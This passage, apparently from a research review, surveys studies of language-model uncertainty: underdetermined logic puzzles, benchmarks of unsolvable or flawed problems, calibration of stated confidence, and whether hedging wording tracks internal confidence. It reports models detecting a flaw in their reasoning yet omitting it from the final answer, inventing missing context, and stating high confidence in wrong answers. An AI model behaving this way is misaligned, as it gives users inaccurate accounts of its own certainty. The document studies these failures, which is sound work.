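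The rule is harder to test on ZebraLogic, because three plausible searches lead to the same solution on 41 of the 48 puzzles. The order of the listed values matters there too. When Hou and Tang reversed it, the share of answers that gave the solution favoured by the new order rose by 33–41 percentage points. The reduced three-house puzzle lists the hobbies as photography, cooking and gardening, so a search of this kind first reaches the table with Peter as photographer. If the list began with gardening, the same clues would lead the search to make him the gardener.

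### Agreement does not show uniqueness

These results suggest that repeated agreement is weak evidence that a puzzle has only one solution, though this is an inference from the experiment and Hou and Tang did not test it. If a model gives its default in 78% of its valid answers, three independent valid answers will all be the default 47% of the time, even though three other solutions exist. At 65%, this happens 27% of the time. Agreement from a second model adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two models often have the same default.

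Agreement across samples is one of the better confidence signals, but it is less informative when a puzzle has several solutions. It separated right from wrong answers fairly well on the factual questions that Matta and colleagues used, each of which had one answer. On an underdetermined puzzle, high agreement may only mean that the model searches in a consistent order. The faithfulness measure has the same weakness, since a model that always returns the same one of four solutions counts as internally certain.

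Disagreement is more informative. Two different tables that both satisfy every clue prove that the solution is not unique. To look for a second table, it helps to change how the puzzle is presented. Hou and Tang measured the spread of answers as

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{B\sum_{w} q(w)^2}$$

where *B* is the number of solutions and *q(w)* is the share of valid answers that give solution *w*. If a puzzle has two solutions and the answers split 80 to 20, breadth is 74%, and an even split gives 100%. Shuffling the clues and the listed values on ZebraLogic raised breadth by 13–26 points in the three smaller models. Telling the model to choose a solution at random raised it by only 1–5 points. But even many shuffled attempts that agree don't prove uniqueness, which requires an exhaustive search of the kind a solver program can do.

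### Problems that lack a fact

Other benchmarks test more directly whether a model recognises that a problem can't be settled. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) uses problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many she has now. The model sees a list of questions it could ask and must pick one whose answer would make the problem solvable.

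Leading models of the time did well on school mathematics word problems and much worse on logic and planning problems. The planning problems ask for the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview chose a correct question in 91% of the word problems, 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. GPT-4o did so in 87%, 27% and 24%.

Li and colleagues then checked whether models failed because they couldn't do the underlying reasoning. They kept only the problems for which a model had solved at least one version with the missing fact restored. GPT-4o's score on the logic problems stayed at 27%. The researchers conclude that a model may be able to solve a problem but unable to identify what is missing from it. For the logic problems, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model could often pass the filter by guessing. The answer to each restored version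 was either true or false, and the model needed to get only one version right, even if there were several.

In a test closer to the filled puzzle table, Li and colleagues mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to solve the complete ones and reply "not sure" to the others. "Not sure" was the right reply for 41.8% of the planning problems. Without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o gave that reply in 0.7% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%. The instructions included this option, so the answer format can't explain why the models hardly used it.

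### The effect of permission to say "unsolvable"

In other tests, the wording of the prompt made a large difference. *ReliableMath* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took 313 solvable competition and course problems and made 1,102 unsolvable versions by removing a condition or adding one that contradicts the rest. Language models wrote and screened these versions, and human evaluators checked them. Each tested model received an ordinary prompt asking for a solution and another that also allowed it to say that the problem is unsolvable or that it doesn't know. The table gives the percentages of solvable problems answered correctly and of unsolvable problems identified as unsolvable.

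| Model | Solvable, ordinary prompt | Solvable, with permission | Unsolvable, ordinary prompt | Unsolvable, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
| o3-mini | 66.5 | 71.6 | 0.1 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 0.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 46.0 | 0.1 | 33.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 61.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 recognised none of the unsolvable problems until the prompt included a sentence allowing it to say that a problem was unsolvable. It then recognised more than half of them and did almost as well as before on the solvable ones. The smallest model in the table hardly changed, so this permission seems to help only models that can detect the flaw. "I don't know" remained rare for every model, at 2.5% of answers or less.

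The word "unsolvable" covers two situations here. The paper's opening illustration asks for *xy*, where *x* and *y* are both greater than 1 and

$$\log_x(y^x) = \log_y(x^{4y}) = 10$$

The two conditions are equivalent to $x\log_x y = 10$ and $4y\log_y x = 10$. Multiplying them gives $4xy = 100$, so $xy = 25$. Without the second condition, $xy$ could be 64 (with $x = 2$ and $y = 32$) or 100 (with $x = y = 10$), among other values. The reduced problem has many solutions, like the three-house puzzle without clue 3, so "unsolvable" describes it only loosely. A model would have done better to reply "the answer depends on $x$".

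The near-zero scores under the ordinary prompt also depend partly on the scoring, because Xue and colleagues looked only at the final answer. They note that models sometimes recognised a problem with the question in their working but did not acknowledge it explicitly. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, translated the same problems into French and Greek and had another language model judge the overall verdict of each response. With this scoring and an ordinary prompt, two Qwen3 models flagged about a quarter of the unsolvable problems, while four other models, including Google's newer Gemma 4, rarely did so. Permission to call a problem unsolvable again raised the rate sharply in every model, but it also led Llama models adapted to French or Greek to call more solvable problems unsolvable in that language.

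### Contradictions that a model can miss

*Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer commercial models on problems with no solution. Some are puzzles, such as mazes with no way out, filled number grids whose duplicates can't be removed without breaking the rules, and sets of four numbers that can't make 24. A program confirmed that each puzzle is impossible. Others are problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with contradictions inserted. The next table compares the two kinds of problem.

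| Model | Ordinary AIME problems solved | Contradictory AIME problems flagged | Impossible puzzles flagged (range over six sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 21.2% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 85.0% | 40.3% | 78–99% |
| GPT-5.1 (low reasoning effort) | 61.7% | 42.5% | 12–100% |

Gemini 3 was the best at solving the competition problems but the worst at noticing when one contradicted itself. There were only 47 contradictory problems, and a DeepSeek model helped to write and check them, so the ranking is uncertain. The gap between puzzles and mathematics is much larger than the gaps between models. Searching a maze shows whether there is an exit, but a model can often derive a number from some of the conditions in a mathematics problem without noticing that another condition rules it out. A solver can make the same mistake on the seven-clue puzzle if it fills in the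 whole table before reading the last clue and never goes back to check it.

A high rate of flagged problems can also mislead. An untrained Qwen3-1.7B flagged 86% of the impossible easy mazes but solved none of the possible ones. A model that labeled every maze impossible would flag 100% of the impossible mazes and solve 0% of the possible ones, so the flagging rate means little without the solve rate.

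### Reasoning training and abstention

Whether reasoning training helps depends on its content and on what the prompt allows. The clearest evidence of harm comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack context. One set consists of school word problems cut down to their last sentence. The researchers counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

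To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained, even on mathematics and science, and often invented the missing context. Letting one of them reason at greater length made its answers to solvable problems more accurate but did not improve abstention, and on one mathematics set made it worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, as in GPT-4o's table of commuters. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no answer but fail to report it.

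Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model released at several stages of its training. Training on example conversations and preference ratings improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, reduced abstention.

*ReliableMath* found partly contrary results. When told they could answer "unsolvable", DeepSeek-R1 identified 55% of the flawed problems and DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, identified 38%. But o3-mini did slightly worse than GPT-4o. Reasoning training may make a model better at detecting a flaw but less likely to mention one unprompted. This would be consistent with both studies, though neither tested it directly.

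Training on flawed problems can reverse the effect. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for correct answers and for flagging impossible problems, and a penalty for calling a solvable problem impossible. The share of impossible problems it flagged rose from 39% to 88%, and the share of solvable problems it solved rose from 43% to 69%. Much of this gain was on the types of puzzle it had trained on. On contradictory AIME problems from later years, its flagging rate rose from 15% to 40%. When the researchers left impossible problems out of training, the model did not learn to detect them, and the penalty alone made it stop refusing altogether.

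## Experiments that ask a model how sure it is

The puzzle benchmarks gave models no way to mark a cell as doubtful. Researchers can instead ask a model how sure it is and compare the figure it gives with the answer key. Most of what we know about verbalized confidence comes from experiments of this kind.

### The standard experiment

Researchers ask the model a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers, and have it state its confidence in each answer. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a typical prompt for multiple-choice questions, asking for a letter and then a number "from 0 (pure guess) to 100 (certain)". A program extracts the answer and the number from each reply, marks the answer, and then calculates a measure such as the ECE or the AUROC over all the questions.

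Some researchers ask the model to state its confidence in the same reply as its answer, and others ask in a follow-up message. Some ask the model to reason first, or to give several guesses with a probability for each. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. For free-text answers, researchers either match strings or have a second language model judge whether the model's answer means the same as the one in the key.

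Mistakes in extracting confidence figures or marking answers can look like findings about the model. The first version of Cacioli's paper reported that the confidence of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, varied widely but barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. But the extraction program had found no confidence figure in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had filled in 50 each time. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC was 0.80.

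Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, describe a marking error of similar size. Their scoring program read only the first character of each reply. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, replies began with words like "Let" or "First", and the average measured accuracy of five models on a set of science questions fell from about 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered nearly all of the loss. With the faulty program, a model that stated 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would have looked far too confident.

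### Better calibrated but still overconfident

Two papers from 2023 reported findings that seem to conflict. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the probabilities chat models state are usually better calibrated than the models' output distributions. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that models are highly overconfident when they state their confidence as a number.

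Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Most of the companies did not release token probabilities, so the researchers drew ten answers to each question and compared the models' stated confidence with the share that gave the most common answer. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE, lower is better) for three of the models.

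| Model | Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Agreement of ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | Agreement of ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4 | Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
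| GPT-4 | Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | Agreement of ten samples | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Claude 1 | Stated, one guess | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| Claude 1 | Stated, four guesses | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |

When ChatGPT gave one guess and a probability, its calibration error was half that of the sampling method on trivia, but only 9% lower on science and 14% lower on TruthfulQA. Claude 1 did slightly worse on those two sets when it stated its confidence than with sampling. The large improvements on these harder sets came from asking for four guesses, each with a probability, and keeping the most likely one. Tian and colleagues describe squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so their figures may not be on quite the same scale as those of later studies.

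The models also chose from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". Converting ChatGPT's phrases to numbers with a survey of 123 people gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.306 on TruthfulQA. Giving each phrase the accuracy it had shown on other questions lowered the ECE to 0.125. A measure of how well the phrases ranked the answers hardly changed (0.503 and 0.492), so the second conversion brought confidence closer to accuracy but didn't make it better at picking out errors.

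Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on commonsense, arithmetic, symbolic, legal and ethical questions. Most of the confidence levels the models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. On school word problems, accuracy was much lower than stated confidence throughout that range. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence. Stated confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. In one comparison, methods that used only the model's text had an AUROC of 0.522, compared with 0.605 for methods that used its internal probabilities.

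Both papers can be right because Tian and colleagues test which of two signals is closer to accuracy, while Xiong and colleagues test whether the stated figure is close enough. ChatGPT's 0.389 on TruthfulQA, for example, is better than 0.451 but still very poor.

The narrow range of stated confidence figures also explains why calibration results depend on how hard the questions are. A model that always states high figures, like Model A in the earlier example, looks well calibrated on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

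### Small models on hard questions

Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit shows how large the error can become. Their main tests used five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. They asked each model 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, using five differently worded prompts, and then asked in a follow-up message for the probability that its answer was correct. The hardest benchmark was MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question.

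| Model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, or roughly 85–98% for models that answered at most 30% of questions correctly. It was also 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities for the same answers. The contrast was sharpest for Llama 3.2 3B, whose token probabilities were fairly well calibrated but whose stated confidence was off by more than 60 points. When asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, every model remained overconfident, and the result changed by less than 10 points for four of the five.

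On the four easier benchmarks, neither signal was consistently better, and in some cases stated confidence was better calibrated. This again fits the models' habit of stating high confidence whatever the question. The 60-point gap describes small models on questions they mostly can't answer, so it shouldn't be applied to chatbots in general.

Some replies contained no confidence figure that the program could extract. With one of the prompts, fewer than 5% of Mistral 7B's replies on three of the benchmarks had a readable figure. Karmakar and Chatterjee left out any combination of model, benchmark and prompt where more than a fifth of the figures were missing. Averaging only the readable figures would have based the results on a small, unrepresentative set of answers.

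### The measurement can decide the winner

Since 2023, researchers have continued to disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal that an answer is correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that part of the disagreement may come from how researchers read the token probability.

The researchers used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Every model gave a guess and a probability in one reply. The researchers then calculated the token probability of each guess, changing only the text that came before it and keeping the guess, the stated probability and the mark fixed. One version used the bare question as this text, and another used the full prompt that had produced the guess.

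| | Average value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the full prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | not given | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than token probability does with the bare question, but worse with the full prompt, even though the answers are identical. On either the ECE or the AUROC, which measure was better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by more than sampling error would explain.

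A plausible reason is that a chat model does not normally answer a question in one word unless told to. If someone asks which planet is the largest, the model may be certain of the answer and still give "Jupiter" a low probability as the first word, because it would usually begin with "The largest planet is". An instruction to give only a short answer removes this problem. When Kim and Kang added such an instruction, without mentioning confidence, most of the difference disappeared.

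The bare question therefore looks like an unfair test of token probability. This does not overturn the result of Tian and colleagues, who measured agreement across sampled answers instead of reading token probabilities. But a claim that models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities, or worse, is hard to interpret without the full prompt. The result also depends on the formula. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated the ECE for token probabilities in two common ways, either using the probability of the chosen letter directly or dividing it by the total for all valid letters. In the most extreme case, the same replies had an ECE of 0.891 with the first method and 0.066 with the second.

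The scale on which a model states its confidence can also affect how well that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) cites an experiment in which this discrimination differed substantially between a 0–20 scale and the usual 0–100 scale, because models tend to give round numbers.

### Rewording the request and changing the answer

A useful confidence figure should stay the same when only the wording of the request changes, but change when the answer does. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested both properties on nine models, from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to GPT-4o, using 4,000 short factual questions.

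The first test used seven requests to ask a model how sure it was of the same answer. The requests varied the scale (0–1, 0–10 or a percentage), used "probability", "confidence" or "certainty", or offered a list of phrases. The standard deviation of the stated figures was about 10 percentage points on average. It was 5.5 points for GPT-4o and 25 points for the smallest OLMo model, where random numbers would have given 27. Some answers varied much more than average. GPT-4o's stated confidence in one answer about a children's television series ranged from 5% to 95% depending on the request.

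Xia and colleagues rank stated confidence as the least robust of the five methods they compared, but the comparison is uneven. They tested stated confidence by rewording the request for a percentage, and tested the other methods, which involve no such request, by rewording the request for the answer. When they tested stated confidence by rewording the request for the answer, its standard deviation dropped to about 3 points, compared with 8 for token probability. Stated confidence therefore changes with the wording of the request for a percentage but is fairly insensitive to the rest of the prompt.

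A model's stated confidence can also be stable but wrong. When Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model named the wrong winner of season 16 of the television show *Dancing with the Stars*, it stated a confidence between 80% and 100% in response to every version of the request. The token probability of that answer was never above 13%.

For the second test, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the model's stated confidence across groups. Stated confidence differed by only 6.5 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The figure was 19 points for token probability and 23 for the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer. Random numbers scored 9 points, because the measure counts differences in either direction. When asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy,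 Mistral gave answers that included drama and reggae, and it stated 85% or 95% confidence in each.

Kim and Kang found something similar when they put an answer where the model's own guess would go and had the model write only the probability. On average, the models gave a correct answer a probability 5.6 points higher than a plausible wrong one. They gave both answers the same probability in 46% of the pairs, and gave the wrong answer a higher one in 22%. An obviously unsuitable answer, taken from a different question, received 18% on average, so the models did react to the answer to some extent. But using a different accepted spelling of a correct answer changed the probability by 11 points, about twice the difference between correct and plausible wrong answers.

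### People and chatbots before and after a test

All of these studies measure confidence in one answer at a time. Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University instead asked chatbots and people to estimate their scores on a whole test, both before and after taking it. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes the experiments, which appeared in the journal *Memory & Cognition* in 2025.

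People and chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identified drawings in a game like Pictionary. Both tended to overestimate their scores beforehand. Afterwards, the people lowered their estimates towards their true scores and remained only slightly overconfident. The chatbots did not lower theirs, and some became more overconfident.

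Google's Gemini had the most extreme result in the drawing game. On average, it predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 drawings, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as the people did. Anthropic's Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots.

The experiments took two years, and the chatbots in them are now old. A model's estimate of how many answers it got right also does not show whether it can tell which ones are wrong. Someone who believes they got 14 right may still know which six were doubtful. The result is more relevant to a user who asks a chatbot to review its own work, since seeing the whole test did not help these chatbots notice how badly they had done.

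How well a model's confidence predicts its errors probably also depends on the task. *Beyond Calibration* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence predicted its errors on mathematics problems much better after it had worked through them than before. A model can check a worked solution but has very little to check when it guesses at a drawing.

### Frontier models in 2026

Cacioli's *Metacognitive Profile Atlas* covers the widest range of recent models. It uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology, and reports an AUROC for each model. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applies the same method to token probabilities.

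Cacioli, an independent researcher, tested 33 models in March and April 2026 on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers school and professional subjects. The prompt did not ask for reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.769 |
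| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.765 |
| GLM-5 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.582 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.498 |

The eight Anthropic models were the most consistent family, scoring from 0.708 to 0.806. GPT-5.4 scored much lower than models of similar strength, and lower than OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-20B, which reached 0.793. The scores for the strongest models are based on few errors. Opus 4.6 answered 95.1% of the questions correctly, leaving about 74 wrong answers to distinguish from the correct ones. Even so, when Cacioli split the questions into random halves, the models ranked similarly on both (a correlation of 0.87).

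Across all 33 models, confidence best separated correct from incorrect answers in applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, with an average AUROC of 0.750. It did so least well in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). Formal reasoning is the group closest to logic puzzles, so a stated percentage may be least useful for those. Cacioli warns against interpreting a single model's pattern across subjects, because those patterns changed too much between the two halves of the questions.

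The atlas also shows that a model's AUROC can rise either because the model doubts its wrong answers more or because it makes fewer confident errors. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.771, compared with 0.565 for the older Gemma 3 27B, mainly because it correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions that the older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. It was hardly more doubtful about those it still got wrong, and its stated confidence averaged 91% on 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong.

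Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's 80 confident errors, but average confidence on the rest fell from 89% to 81%. Both changes would help users, and the lower confidence makes the remaining errors easier to spot.

These averages also give some idea of calibration. On questions that an earlier model had answered correctly but the later one got wrong, the later model's stated confidence averaged 72% for Opus 4.7, 85% for DeepSeek-R1 and 91% for Gemma 4. A reader who believed those figures would have trusted most of these wrong answers. Independent measurements like these matter because developers' release reports often leave out calibration, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found.

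Reasoning models seem somewhat better at stating their confidence, although there is little direct evidence. The version of Qwen3 Next 80B that reasons before answering had an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.637 for the ordinary chat version. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* that models that take images as well as text were often miscalibrated, but those that reason with images were consistently better calibrated.

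A good score on one kind of request does not predict a good score on another. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* had also tested 20 of the 33 models, asking them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Across these 20 models, the rank correlation between performance in the battery and the AUROC of stated percentages was 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers in the battery, although its percentages on MMLU were among the more informative. Several Gemma 3 models did acceptably in the battery, but their percentages were nearly useless.

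### Is stated confidence unrelated to correctness?

An AUROC of 0.5 is the usual criterion for calling confidence unrelated to accuracy, and *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it in those words. By that standard, confidence is unrelated to accuracy in some models, but not in most recent ones.

| Source | Models | Questions | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
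| Xia and colleagues | Nine, from OLMo 2 7B to GPT-4o | 4,000 short factual questions | 0.51 to 0.73, average 0.63 |
| Kim and Kang | Five open models, 7–9B | Four sets of short questions | Average 0.70 |
| Cacioli | 33 models, from 1B to frontier | Up to 1,500 from MMLU | 0.50 to 0.81 |

Gemma 3 1B is the clearest case of no relationship between stated confidence and correctness. Its AUROC of 0.498 is at chance, and the estimate is precise because it is based on a large number of errors. OLMo 2 32B also scored at chance, with an AUROC of 0.506 in the tests by Xia and colleagues, so the problem is not confined to the smallest models.

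*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B stated confidence at or near the maximum for 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, of which it got 57% right. Its stated confidence varied so little that its AUROC was 0.554, near chance. The spread of the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions, so the model had information about likely errors that was missing from the percentages it wrote.

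At the high end, an AUROC of 0.8 reflects a real relationship between a model's confidence and its correctness, so a user could reasonably check low-confidence answers first. But it is well below the 0.95 that a reliable filter needed in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

A model could also have an AUROC above 0.5 without assessing the particular answer it gave. Xia and colleagues simulated questions ranging evenly from trivial to impossible, and a confidence score that depended only on how hard each question was. This score was almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.83, higher than that of any model in the atlas.

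Real models took some account of the answer, since they gave low confidence to answers borrowed from other questions. But their confidence changed little when a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one, which suggests that much of the information in a stated percentage concerns the question rather than the particular answer. A user can use the percentage to spot risky questions, but it is less useful for deciding which of two different tables to believe after running the same puzzle twice.

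## How chatbots word answers when nobody asks how sure they are

People who ask a chatbot when a bridge opened, or whether voters need identification, rarely ask how sure it is. They can judge its confidence only by whether the reply includes a "probably" or a caveat. The percentages a model states on request are a poor guide to this wording, because a model that would say "60%" if asked may otherwise give the same answer without any hedge.

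### How researchers score ordinary sentences

A second language model, the judge, splits a reply into claims and rates how decisive each one sounds, from 0 to 1. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues gave their judge rated examples to follow. A bare "The answer is 100" gets 1.0, a sentence saying someone "was probably born in" a French town gets 0.689, and one that calls the odds "about even" gets 0.506. They estimate the answering model's internal confidence from 20 further answers, counting an unclear case as half a contradiction.

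The faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The bridge is in Porto. It probably opened in 1886." The first claim has a decisiveness of 1 and the second about 0.7. None of the 20 further answers names another city, but 12 give another year, so internal confidence is 1 for the city and 0.4 for the year. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, and the score is

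$$1 - \frac{0 + 0.3}{2} = 0.85$$

Without "probably", the second gap would be 0.6 and the score 0.70. The score would still look respectable, even though the reply firmly states a year that the model's answers usually contradict, because the safe claim about the city offsets half of the gap.

Researchers usually report the adjusted version of this score, which gives equal weight to each level of internal confidence. A model that is always firm scores *v* on answers with internal confidence *v*, so its adjusted score is the average of *v* between 0 and 1, which is 0.5. Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores internal uncertainty. But the same formula gives a higher score to a model that attaches the same half-hearted hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, to everything:

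$$\int_0^1 \bigl(1-|1-v|\bigr)\,dv = 0.5 \qquad\qquad \int_0^1 \bigl(1-|0.5-v|\bigr)\,dv = 0.75$$

Neither model's wording varies with its uncertainty. A model that always sounds equally firm should therefore score near 0.5, but a rise to 0.75 doesn't prove that a model has learned to hedge in the right places.

The score also depends on how internal uncertainty is measured. Liu and colleagues redid part of their work using the probability that a model gives to "True" when shown its own answer, instead of using repeated answers. On questions about obscure people and works, GPT-4o mini's score hardly changed (from 0.50 to 0.48), but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 0.52 to 0.14.

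### Firm by default

Yona and colleagues tested five models of the time, three from Google's Gemini family and two from OpenAI's GPT family, on two sets of factual questions. One set, PopQA, includes many questions about little-known people and works, and the other consists of real search queries. When the researchers simply asked for an answer, the models' adjusted scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. The models never hedged, even though their answers often disagreed when a question was repeated. But the prompt asked for a full answer of at most one sentence, which left little room for caveats.

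Telling the models to hedge if uncertain helped unevenly. Gemini Ultra's score rose from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA but reached only 0.59 on the search queries. Adding worked examples of good hedging lowered its PopQA score to 0.53, though it raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63. The models often hedged on answers they gave consistently but not on answers that kept changing.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. These covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, commonsense reasoning and questions with no answer. When the models got no instruction about uncertainty, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Average decisiveness was close to 1 even where the models were very unsure. Using the best of four simple requests to express uncertainty for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

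The researchers also checked whether each model hedged more on datasets where its internal confidence was lower. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average internal confidence was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis included results from prompts that asked the models to hedge, so a lack of such requests does not explain the finding.

The lowest individual scores were 0.00, which Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both received on a set of questions about spotting invented content. A firm model would score that low only if its repeated answers contradicted nearly everything it wrote, so a fault in the scoring seems more likely than wording that bad. Leaving that dataset out raises GPT-4o mini's average from 0.45 to 0.50, the score of a model that is always firm.

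### What the MetaFaith prompts changed

MetaFaith is also the name of a method in which a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes a standing instruction telling the tested model that it is highly aware of its own uncertainty. The most successful version adds examples of hedging phrases. Across the ten datasets, these instructions raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and largely preserved accuracy.

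To find out which part of the instruction mattered, Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedging examples. The table gives adjusted scores on PopQA. Where it shows two figures, they are for instructions written by the two models.

| Model | No instruction | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Examples and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
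| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The self-awareness part helped every model, and the researchers call it crucial. But the hedging examples alone account for half to about three-quarters of the gain over the simple request, so much of the improvement may come from showing a model a wider range of phrases.

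None of these scores exceeds 0.75, which a model would earn by adding the same half-hearted hedge to every answer. The models may still have varied their hedging. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith replies to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, which they might not have done if every reply had carried the same caveat. But the score alone can't distinguish better-placed hedges from more hedging overall.

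### Does "probably" keep its meaning?

All of these scores are based on how people interpret hedges, but a model might use a hedge differently and still be consistent. If a model always used "perhaps" in answers that it repeats nine times out of ten, a regular user could learn to read the word as a sign of confidence.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's internal confidence across the sentences containing a given epistemic marker. They instructed the models to hedge precisely, with at most one marker per sentence. The results therefore concern what hedges mean when a model is told to use them, not how often it would hedge unprompted.

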